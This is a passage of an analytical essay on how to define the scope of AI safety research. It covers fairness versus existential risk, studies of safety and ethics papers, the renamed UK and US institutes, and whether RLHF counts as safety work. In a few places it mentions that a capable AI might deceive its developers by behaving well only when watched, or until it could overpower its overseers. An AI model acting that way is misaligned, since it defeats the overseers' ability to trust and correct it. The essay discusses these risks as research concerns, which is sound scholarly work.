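Critch rates robustness low but fairness much higher. Robustness ranks low partly because companies need it before they can sell anything, so they will pay for it anyway. On fairness, Critch reasons that when researchers show how to meet a public demand on AI companies, the companies find it harder to dismiss such demands as impossible, which makes AI easier to govern. Someone who cares only about existential risk can therefore rank fairness well above robustness and preference learning. Delaney and colleagues, who surveyed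 work on large-scale risks, instead included robustness and human feedback and left fairness out.

Neglect also seems a poor permanent boundary, because a field defined by it would have to drop a topic whenever it became popular. Critch scored fairness as more neglected than robustness in 2015 but equally neglected in 2020.

A better argument for separation is that catastrophic risk needs different methods. Critch and Krueger warn that a technique may work on present systems, fail on more powerful ones and leave people with a false sense of security. Krueger adds in a later post that a sufficiently capable AI might trick its developers by behaving well when it needs to. A bank testing a credit-scoring model can ignore that possibility, but researchers who cannot ignore it need their own methods and probably their own specialists.

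But researchers can specialize in catastrophic harm within a field that also covers other harms. Critch and Krueger themselves say that most work relevant to existential safety also bears on smaller problems, and that questions of fairness and accountability could become matters of survival as AI gains influence. In 2020 they also judged that the systems then in use were too limited to pose an existential risk, which made present and future safety easy to separate. Developers now test new models for dangerous abilities before release, so a single experiment can address both present and future safety.

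The two groups also have different intellectual backgrounds. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which measured how separately safety and ethics researchers work, Roytburg and Miller trace the safety tradition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on existential risk. They say it was then heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. This history helps explain why there are two communities but doesn't justify keeping them apart.

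Other critics worry that the term "safety" gives no guidance if it covers everything. After the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained that the summit's declaration had expanded safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine America's workplace safety regulator also having to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. Fearnley and Habli, who quote both men, warn that treating everything as a safety issue could make the concept "operationally meaningless".

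This is a serious problem for a regulator, who has to know what to inspect. It matters less for a field overview, which can cover a wide field and sort the work under headings. It also gives no particular reason to draw the boundary at catastrophic harm, since Fearnley and Habli count existential risk among the things that have broadened the word's meaning.

### A narrow rule in writing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* sets a narrow scope, covering only research related to existential catastrophe. The institute is a nonprofit that funds and campaigns for work on large-scale risks from technology. Its definition covers analysis of how AI would be most likely to cause such a catastrophe and which research could prevent one, including arguments that existing research agendas are misguided. It also covers technical research that could, if successful,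 help reduce the risk to an extremely low level. For example, interpretability research qualifies to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system could cause an existential catastrophe in unfamiliar situations.

The institute does not automatically count work on smaller harms, such as preventing driverless cars from crashing or preventing racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending. Nor does it automatically count work that makes AI more competent in general. Either kind can qualify if researchers do it as part of a "coherent plan" for applying the results to existential risk.

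The rule largely avoids the criticism that it arbitrarily excludes research on present systems, because any such research can qualify with a suitable plan. It also applies the same standard to a fairness project and a capabilities project, which seems right if existential risk is the only concern. However, the institute does not explain how to tell a coherent plan from a hopeful paragraph in an introduction. A team that writes fluently about existential risk might get ordinary product work accepted, while a team with a more useful result but no interest in the subject would not qualify because it would have no plan.

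### Does harm have to be physical?

Safety engineers also disagree about harm, though more about which kinds count than about its scale. They usually define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Harm has traditionally meant damage to people's health or property, and more recently it has also included damage to the environment.

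Fearnley and Habli argue that safety has undergone "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. Psychologists first used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The concept later expanded vertically, to milder cases such as single or unintended acts, and horizontally, to new kinds of cases such as adults shunning a colleague. Fearnley and Habli find that safety in AI has expanded vertically to include emotional wellbeing, and horizontally to include existential risk and systemic injustices such as entrenched discrimination. They do not say whether this is good overall, but they see a benefit in developers having to specify which harms they mean when writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

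*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) proposes including psychological harm and leaving out systemic harm. One of its examples is Dora, an automated assistant that holds clinical consultations with patients by telephone. If Dora handles all the easy cases, clinicians will see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner.

They show how an engineer could analyse psychological harm with a bow-tie diagram. The engineer puts an unwanted event in the middle, such as a chatbot producing abusive text. The causes go on the left, such as poor monitoring by the developer, and the consequences go on the right, such as severe distress. Between the causes and the event, the engineer adds measures to prevent it, such as more testing with hostile prompts. Between the event and the consequences, the engineer adds measures to limit the damage, such as a cap on how much anyone can use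 the chatbot. Fearnley and colleagues doubt that such methods can handle systemic harms, which develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and economics.

Their objection works well for harms like the erosion of democratic norms, but less well for discrimination, which they also call systemic. An engineer can put "the model rejects qualified applicants of one race more often" in the middle of a bow-tie diagram and measure how often it happens. Their definition of psychological harm also readmits much of what they exclude. It covers any emotional or mental suffering, including temporary frustration, and they accept that people whom a faulty system has wrongly accused of debt or denied care have probably suffered psychologically. A biased credit-scoring model would have similar victims, so its harm would be in scope, though engineers would still have to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

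Safety engineers' methods also change. Fearnley and colleagues note that these engineers learned to assess environmental damage by working with other specialists, and propose doing the same for psychological harm. They don't rule out that this could work for some systemic harms.

Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, centres safety on physical and psychological harm, but says that discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy matter whether people class them as safety or as responsible AI. He wants safety engineers to consider these harms where they are causally relevant, for instance by avoiding safety measures that make existing inequalities worse. He also classes unintended harm as safety and malicious, intended harm as security. An overview that followed him would leave out most misuse, as Arb Research says its own does.

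None of this settles whether only catastrophic harms should be in scope. Human extinction counts as a harm because it involves death, the least controversial harm in safety engineering. But engineers have no good way to estimate how likely people are to lose control of AI. Excluding harms for that reason would rule out existential risk and most systemic harms, leaving a field that neither side of the original dispute wants.

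### Motive or effect

The Safety Conception defines safety research as research "aimed at" preventing or reducing harm, which could refer to the researchers' motives or to what their work would do. Suppose two laboratories publish the same method for making image classifiers more robust, one to protect pedestrians from driverless cars and the other to sell more cameras. If motive is the criterion, only the first paper is safety research, even though anyone can use either to protect pedestrians. This is very close to the gatekeeping that Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticise, in which similar experiments are treated differently because of how their authors frame them. Their ideal community would rank projects by expected contribution, which does not depend on motive.

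Authors also adjust their stated aims to suit their readers. Hendrycks has explained that he and his colleagues wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. He then presented many of the same research areas in a forum post about reducing existential risk. Someone classifying the two documents by stated aim might put them in different fields.

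Critch and Krueger instead chose research directions by their potential effect. They included directions that people could use to improve existential safety, and expected researchers to pursue many of them for unrelated reasons. They did not require a direction to be free of harmful side effects, because hardly any would have qualified. Judging research by its effect makes it hard to decide what to exclude. Faster computer chips would speed up every safety experiment, but nobody would call chip design safety research for that reason. One way to set a limit is to require a direct connection to safety, as ETO does.

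Actual effects would be a bad test as well, because a careful attempt to detect deception in language models would not count as safety research if it failed. The Future of Life Institute's phrase "could, if successful" gives a better test, which is what the work would do if it achieved its technical goal. A knowledgeable reader can often judge this from the method. Most compilers read only titles and abstracts, where authors tend to state their aims, so they may sort by motive even if they intend to sort by effect. They could reduce this problem by recording the stated aim and the likely use separately.

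### One term for funders and describers?

A funder with limited money has to turn most projects down, so a narrow definition can be useful even if it excludes good work. Someone describing the field loses little by including a project, since readers can filter it out. Much of the dispute comes from using one definition both to choose what to fund and to describe the field.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, sees some value in the ambiguity of the term "AI safety". He calls AI safety a boundary object, meaning that different communities can work together on it with a loose common understanding and no agreed definition. But he also shows how much their meanings can differ. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats discrimination as a safety problem, whereas SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, focused on mass casualties and very large financial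 losses. A model could be safe by one standard and unsafe by the other. The ambiguity may help people form a coalition, but it doesn't help anyone decide which papers to count as AI safety.

Critch prefers to use "AI safety" for avoiding risks from AI in general, including those from self-driving cars, and "AI existential safety" for the extreme special case of existential risk. With these terms, the Safety Conception and the Future of Life Institute's definition don't conflict, since the institute defines only existential safety research. This would not fully satisfy Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who object to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name, and want shared conferences and no division between "ethics" and "safety" teams at AI companies. But a funder can have a narrow programme without founding a separate discipline, just as a charity can fund only cancer research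 without denying that cardiology is medicine.

People who survey the field have less excuse for using a narrow definition under a broad title. If they applied the institute's definition and called the result an overview of AI safety, readers could easily conclude that hardly anyone was working on discrimination by AI systems.

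## What happens to fairness and ethics research?

Fairness research has its own conferences, surveys and vocabulary, so it carries on whether or not overviews of AI safety list it. Leaving it out could still do harm if safety and fairness researchers lose touch with each other, or if governments support only what they call safety. Two large studies of conference papers give some idea of how far apart the two groups are. The recent history of the British and American AI safety institutes shows how quickly officials can change what they mean by safety.

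### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or trustworthy systems. They wrote lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and 11,831 papers matched at least one keyword. They then used a Google language model to check whether each paper was mainly about AI safety or AI ethics, which left 6,442.

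The keywords were too crude to use alone, so a language model screened the papers they matched. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and the ethics keywords matched 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. The language model did better. Two people checked 120 of its decisions, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. However, it screened only papers that had passed the keyword search, so it could not recover the ethics papers that the keywords had missed.

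The keywords also determined each paper's label. A paper was "pure safety" if it matched only safety keywords (2,874 papers), "pure ethics" if it matched only ethics keywords (2,959) and "mixed" if it matched both (609). Some of these labels must be accidental, because the safety list includes "testing" and "validation". A paper on racial bias could count as mixed because its abstract mentions validating the results. Authors were labelled the same way, based on all their papers.

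Roytburg and Miller then measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, linking any two who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1% of these links joined authors in the same camp. If the two camps were equal in size and authors chose collaborators at random, the figure would be about 50%.

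To check that the result was not a fluke, they compared the real network with null models, randomised versions that keep some of its features and destroy others. One null model kept all the links but shuffled the authors' labels, and the other kept each author's number of links but changed whom the links went to. They ran each model 1,000 times, and it hardly ever produced as much homophily as the real network.

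### Reconciling the 83.1% with the mixed authors

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That description is hard to reconcile with their author counts, in which 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%) were mixed, 1,233 were pure safety and 1,003 were pure ethics.

Their description can't be right under their own labelling rule. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author write a paper together, it counts towards both authors' labels, so at least one of them becomes mixed. Pure safety authors and pure ethics authors are therefore never directly linked, and homophily would have been 100% if the calculation had covered only pure authors.

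Their other figures indicate that they instead sorted everyone into two camps, probably by putting each mixed author on the side that most of that author's keywords came from. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links go to other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links go to other ethics researchers. If there were only two camps, with 100 links between them, there would be about 277 links within safety (73.5% of 377) and about 214 within ethics (68.2% of 314). That would put 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, within a camp. The same calculation reproduces the totals in every other case they report, to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

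If so, the two figures are compatible. Half of the repeat authors have published something that matches each list, but most of their co-authors lean the same way as they do. The field is divided, but much less than if it were two communities that never work together.

The comparison with shuffled labels probably exaggerates the division too. Authors get their labels from the same papers that link them. If two people write one safety paper together and one other paper each, they share half their record, so they will tend to end up in the same camp even if neither chooses collaborators by camp. Shuffling the authors' labels removes this effect from the shuffled network but not from the real one. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then work out the authors' labels again. There is also no figure for any other pair of neighbouring subjects, such as machine translation and speech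 recognition, so it is hard to say whether 83.1% is unusual.

### A few well-connected people

According to the same paper's abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, but the results inside the paper are about authors. Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors connecting each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors, roughly 230 people.

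This concentration has little to do with safety and ethics in particular, because a few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, whichever two groups one chooses. The figure was 86.4% when the researchers shuffled the authors' labels and 77.0% when they rewired the links. Once they removed the 100 best-connected authors, no chains ran through the top 1%, but this also happened in both null models, so it doesn't support the claim that the connection is unusually fragile.

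The evidence on distance is better. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher could reach each other, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics researchers were therefore slightly less connected to one another than to safety researchers, which doesn't fit the idea of two close-knit camps. At seven steps, the gap between the camps was no longer statistically significant.

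Roytburg and Miller point out that co-authorship doesn't show who reads or cites whom. They also left out journals and preprints. This probably affects ethics more than safety, since lawyers, philosophers and sociologists often publish in journals.

### Safety overtakes ethics

Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers by topic, all from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using the two-stage procedure described earlier, they identified 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

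Silva and Oduro wanted to test an argument from Black studies. The theorist Sylvia Wynter holds that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he stood for all of humanity. They therefore expected a field that claims to protect humanity to overlook harm to Black people, and they set out which results would contradict them. For example, if work on race had grown alongside safety at the big machine learning conferences, they would have been wrong about where the research appears.

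Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Their share rose most between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. Ethics papers grew from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, slightly fewer than safety. The gap was wider at the seven machine learning and language conferences, which had 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers in 2025.

The two kinds of paper also rely on different evidence:

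| Feature of the paper, judged from its title and abstract | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Relies on automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analyses the inside of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Uses data from human participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Draws on systems already in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

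Only eight safety papers mention race, six of them just as an attribute in a dataset. No safety paper names Black or African-diaspora communities, while 77 ethics papers do.

### What follows from the narrow definition

Silva and Oduro chose a deliberately narrow definition of safety, centred on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. They drew it from research agendas and AI companies' published safety frameworks. These frameworks specify which model abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, require the company to add safeguards. Most set no such requirement for discrimination, though Silva and Oduro note that NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks cover it.

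Several of the results depend on this choice. Safety overtook ethics in 2025 by only 69 papers, and about a third of that year's safety papers, roughly 420, were on interpretability or monitoring. Counting those papers separately would leave ethics well ahead. Safety might have overtaken ethics sooner if it included the papers on reliability, as it would in many overviews.

Part of the 38-fold growth in safety must also come from how Silva and Oduro define their classes, though this can't explain all of it. As researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, work on hostile inputs moved from the reliability class to the safety class.

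The absence of Black communities from safety papers is the most striking result, and it depends the most on the definition. Research on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. Several papers in the collection found that attempts to make models less toxic, or to align them, hurt speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro's procedure classified all of these as ethics. A reviewer who considers the side effects of alignment training a safety matter would have classified at least one of them as safety, and the count would no longer be zero. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their finding that race research is classified as ethics is "partly true by construction".

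The 11.3% figure should be read with similar care. An abstract counted as mentioning harm to people only if it referred to harm that AI does to people or social groups. A reference to catastrophic risk alone was not enough, so an abstract about preventing an AI catastrophe that would kill people could be left out. The share also varied by subject, from 2% of interpretability papers to 46% of papers on auditing. Much of the contrast with ethics probably arises because interpretability is the largest safety subject, and a paper about the internal workings of a model has little reason to discuss victims.

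### What doesn't depend on it

Silva and Oduro offer three measures that they say do not depend on how they classified each paper. The best of these is where research on race appears, which can be measured without a definition of safety. Of 254 papers in which race was a central or substantial topic, 139 (55%) were at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of the collection. The rest were at language conferences (85) and machine learning conferences (30).

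Another measure is the vocabulary each abstract uses for racial harm. Of the 254 papers, 245 used the language of ethics, such as "bias" and "fairness", three used the language of safety or both, and six used neither. This evidence is useful, but it has a limitation. When the language model judged the vocabulary, it had access to its earlier classification of each paper as safety or ethics, which could have influenced its judgment.

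The remaining measure is how often safety papers mention race. This seems to depend on the definition of safety, because the definition decides which papers are counted. Still, Silva and Oduro's safety category for tests of harmful and untrustworthy outputs explicitly includes biased outputs, yet none of its 91 papers made race a central or substantial topic.

Silva and Oduro looked for race only in the safety and ethics papers, so all three measures miss papers they classed as reliability or general machine learning. They also worked from titles and abstracts, so the measures miss any paper that discusses race only in its results section.

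They checked the labels with a second language model, and one of the authors reviewed the disagreements:

| Label | Agreement between models | Cohen's kappa | Disagreements in which the human sided with the study's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions harm to people | 85% | 0.70 | 25 of 32 |
| Race is central or substantial | 98% | 0.75 | 11 of 12 |
| Names Black communities | nearly 100% | 0.91 | 8 of 12 |
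| Vocabulary used for racial harm | 96% | 0.46 | 11 of 11 |

The kappa for vocabulary is low because both models put nearly every paper under ethics, so they would often have agreed by chance. In all four mistakes about naming Black communities, the study had missed a paper, so its count of 77 is a minimum.

These results are good evidence that conference papers mostly don't count research on racial harm as safety. They are weaker evidence for Wynter's explanation. Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm is treated as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is, but they did not measure severity. Much the same pattern would appear if safety researchers left race to colleagues who know more about it and have their own conferences. The observation about alignment training is harder to explain by this division of labour, because there the harm comes from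 safety researchers' own methods.

Silva and Oduro's screening matched only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety labels that could be compared, but 81% of the 2,091 ethics labels. People seem to agree much more on what counts as AI ethics than on what counts as AI safety.

### The distraction argument

Many ethics researchers object to being left out, and also argue that talk of human extinction draws money, talent and attention away from harms that AI is already doing, especially to marginalised people. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument, and describe the result as "deferred justice", in which equality waits until someone has dealt with a speculative future risk.

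Some prominent people have made statements that support the critics' case, and Silva and Oduro quote two of them. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once we are extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that he considered digital intelligence replacing people a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination.

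The argument needs these premises:

1. The resources available for dealing with harms from AI are limited.
2. Concern about existential risk takes a large share of them.
3. Without that concern, a good part of this share would have gone to present harms.
4. Spending it on present harms would have done more good.

*The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) reports a cruder charge about motives, that people who warn of extinction are distracting the public from their business interest in the spread of AI. This may be true of some of them, but it doesn't bear on whether their warnings are correct.

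One reply is that ethics research is large and well established, and that other people already survey it. Silva and Oduro found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the six years. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled while the conferences tripled in size, so ethics papers made up a growing share of the total even as safety research grew quickly. Existing reviews include a survey of bias and fairness in machine learning, from which Roytburg and Miller drew some of their ethics keywords, and a review of the first four years of FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability, which Silva and Oduro cite. Leaving this work out of a safety overview does not hide it, and the compilers may reasonably prefer to spend their time on material that nobody else has collected.

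This is a good defence of a narrow reading list, but it only partly answers the distraction argument. The third premise is about what would have happened otherwise, and ethics research might have grown even faster without the competition. Conference papers also don't show where grants went or whom ministers listened to. Settling that would take records of funding and appointments, which neither study has. Separate surveys also help only people who know to look for them.

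Safety researchers, for their part, complain that recommendations such as "be more inclusive" are too vague for an engineer to implement. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. It is a fair criticism of some ethics research but a poor reason to exclude fairness from technical overviews. In Silva and Oduro's collection, 883 papers deal mainly with the fair allocation of things like loans and jobs, and researchers on this subject routinely define fairness mathematically and test whether a model meets the definition.

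Not everyone who works on present harms wants to be included. Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, advises people who do this work to resist the "safety" label. He draws on political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of civil rights in the United States. The Truman administration promised Black Americans a right to safety from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, this implied that police violence was lawful as long as officers followed procedure, and reformers ended up modernising police departments instead of reducing the violence. Chen fears that "safe AI" will similarly lead campaigners to ask only for audits and risk reports, when they really object to surveillance and workers' loss of power.

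His analogy shows how this could happen, not that it will, and audits have sometimes been how people first discovered discrimination. Still, the analogy complicates the case for a wide boundary. Silva and Oduro similarly warn against reading their results as a reason to absorb research on race into safety on safety's existing terms.

### The British institute changes its name

Governments quickly widened AI safety to include social harms. According to the UK government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2 November 2023), the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four priorities for the institute's early tests of AI systems: societal impacts, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination;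 abilities useful to criminals and terrorists; the strength of a system's safeguards; and loss of control. Matt Clifford, who had helped organise that year's AI Safety Summit for the prime minister, told a committee of the UK Parliament that the organisers saw bias and discrimination as "dimensions of safety".

On 14 February 2025 a new UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government's announcement, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work on criminal misuse.

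Ministers presented this as a clarification. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee the same day, Kyle (2025) said that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

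The founding documents contradict this description of the institute's official remit, since they list biased outputs and discrimination among the things it would probably test for. Kyle may still have been right about what the staff spent their time on, because the documents only list likely priorities. But his remark in Munich largely didn't address the original plan to test for bias, since researchers can measure a model's biases without deciding what counts as bias for everyone else.

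The scope now explicitly includes fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms to individuals. It also still includes loss of control, as Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come from the models themselves. The new boundary is therefore not the one that philosophers have been arguing about. A security service or a police force would recognise most of the list as its business. Concern about national security and crime seems to have done more to push bias out than concern about extinction, contrary to what the distraction argument would lead one to expect.

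### The American institute drops "safety" altogether

American officials had also used a broad definition. At the time of the 2023 summit, Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen cites her speech as an example of politicians using the word "safety" to bring the two sides together.

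The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), published on 3 June, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's tests would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess foreign AI systems and guard against foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome. The statement does not mention bias or fairness. Unlike Kyle's letter, it does not mention loss of control either, and officials could use the word "demonstrable" to justify leaving that risk out of the tests.

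A year later, on 29 May 2026, NIST (the federal standards agency that houses the centre) also took "Safety Institute" out of the name of a research consortium it had founded with more than 280 organisations. One of the consortium's six task groups still has "Bias Effects" in its title, but the work NIST lists for it is on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. The aim is to make language models useful for intelligence analysis.

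An inclusion rule based on the official remits would have included fairness in 2023 and removed it in 2025, although the research had not changed. An official remit is good evidence of what a government wants from one organisation at one time, but much weaker evidence of what the field consists of, especially when, as in Britain, another part of the same department funds the work the institute has dropped.

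### A safety review that includes fairness

Some researchers, by contrast, include fairness and ethics in AI safety. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing AI systems. They adopted Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety and included benchmarks on ethics, fairness and privacy as well as alignment and hostile inputs. They searched preprints and machine learning, language and fairness conferences for papers containing the word "benchmark" and at least one of a list of terms such as "safety", "fairness" or "bias".

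The wide scope let them compare tests that narrower reviews would treat separately, and many had the same faults. By their count, 170 of the 210 benchmarks use prompts fixed in advance and test only for well-understood problems. A typical fairness benchmark swaps one demographic group for another in a set of template sentences, and a typical security benchmark tries a fixed list of known tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Both kinds can miss problems that their designers didn't anticipate.

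Scoring is another shared weakness. In 166 of the benchmarks, the main or only result is the proportion of answers in one of two categories, such as biased or unbiased, or harmful or harmless. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harms, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for their scale. A model that often makes mildly stereotyped remarks could therefore score worse than one that occasionally denies somebody medical care.

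Yu and colleagues also found that knowledge was not passing between the fields. Researchers have documented that AI systems can harm vulnerable groups more than others, but safety tests rarely cover this. Only five of the 210 benchmarks dealt with this or similar problems that are well known in other areas of research. This is stronger evidence for a wide boundary than the co-authorship figures, because it identifies knowledge that safety researchers could have used but mostly didn't.

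Overviews need not all have the same scope. The review is about how to design a good test, and fairness and security specialists can learn from each other about that even if they disagree about which harms matter most. A guide to research on loss of control would gain less from including fairness. The count of 210 benchmarks doesn't measure the size of either field, because Yu and colleagues weren't trying to collect them all. They stopped adding benchmarks once new ones no longer revealed new kinds of problem, which they first noticed after about 160.

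## Is training models on human feedback safety research?

Overviews of AI safety often leave out fairness research even though it reduces harm. RLHF raises the opposite problem, because a new variant of it would meet all five of the inclusion rules compared earlier, even though some people who fear an AI catastrophe think RLHF has brought one closer. It is also part of how companies make any chatbot, so an overview that counts everyone who works on it describes a much bigger field than one that doesn't.

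### How an alignment method became a product method

A language model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with three more questions, as if it were writing an exam paper. Developers usually start by training it on good answers written by people, which they call supervised fine-tuning. RLHF then has three steps:

1. People look at pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
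2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers an answer with score *a* to one with score *b* is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time.
3. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which would otherwise tend to find bad answers that the reward model overrates.

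RLHF began as alignment research because people can recognise many things they can't specify. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* cites an early experiment in which researchers spent two hours writing a formula to reward a simulated robot for doing a backflip. The robot's backflip was more elegant when it learned from human feedback alone than when it was trained with the formula. People worried about very capable AI faced a harder version of this problem, since nobody knew how to write a formula for human values.

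The safety rationale, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains, is that if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, training makes safer answers more likely. But raters also reward helpful answers, and the same training turns an erratic text predictor into something people can use. RLHF requires fairly few resources and works alongside other kinds of training, so developers now use it by default. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it the foundational technique of the current era in AI alignment and says all the leading labs use it.

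### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and left at the start of 2021. In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he published an essay defending that work. He had thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to act in ways they rated highly. He expected this to run into trouble, because people can't always tell whether an action will turn out well, and a system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. But most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they took no interest in these deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would move on to fixing them.

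Christiano also thought researchers would learn more by building such systems and studying how they fail than by arguing about them beforehand. More ambitious proposals need many of the same components. In debate, for example, AI systems argue with each other and a person judges which one is right, so the systems still have to learn from human judgements.

Some critics say that RLHF covers up problems because it teaches a model to avoid only the bad behaviour that raters notice. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without it when they want to study those problems, and that companies would otherwise find cruder ways to hide the same faults. He answered the objection that RLHF speeds up AI by saying that it had little effect on companies' revenue at the time, and that they would have adopted it anyway once it affected revenue more. He also thought that holding back useful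 techniques could make later progress more abrupt.

He did not claim that all work on RLHF is alignment research. He said each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure, and he rejected the vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. In the comments he also conceded a point that weakens his case for starting early. He had expected the follow-up methods, such as debate, to start giving interesting results with fairly small models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger, so safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime.

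### The $10 billion objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of research investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

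Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was an easy-to-use conversational assistant, released when the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He expected that supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka later pointed to Bing Chat, an early-2023 chatbot that became notorious for hostile replies and that Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. The example therefore can't show how much RLHF contributed.

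Habryka and Christiano were closer on the size of the effect than their opening exchange suggests. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including what companies like Google spend internally. Ten billion dollars would be 2% to 5% of that, which Christiano said he could probably accept. Christiano estimated that, overall, not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, partly because he expected an unusually large share of the extra money to go straight into building human-level AI. Both estimates are for ChatGPT, so RLHF's share would be smaller. Habryka also worried that more companies would join the race, which a delay measured in weeks doesn't capture.

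The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen makes a broader version of the objection in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He accepts that alignment techniques reduce the danger of losing control of AI, at least in the short term. But he argues that they also make AI systems acceptable to customers, governments and the press, which brings in money for more powerful systems. Militaries or criminals can then adapt the same techniques for their own purposes. Nielsen thinks the greatest danger comes from the power that such systems would give whoever controls them, and alignment does not remove that danger.

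If Habryka and Nielsen are right, RLHF may have done more harm than good, but it could still be safety research. Early airbags killed some children and small adults, but the engineers who designed them were still working on safety. An overview can include a line of research and report the case against it, as Arb Research does by listing critiques in its entry on iterative alignment.

### What happens to a head count

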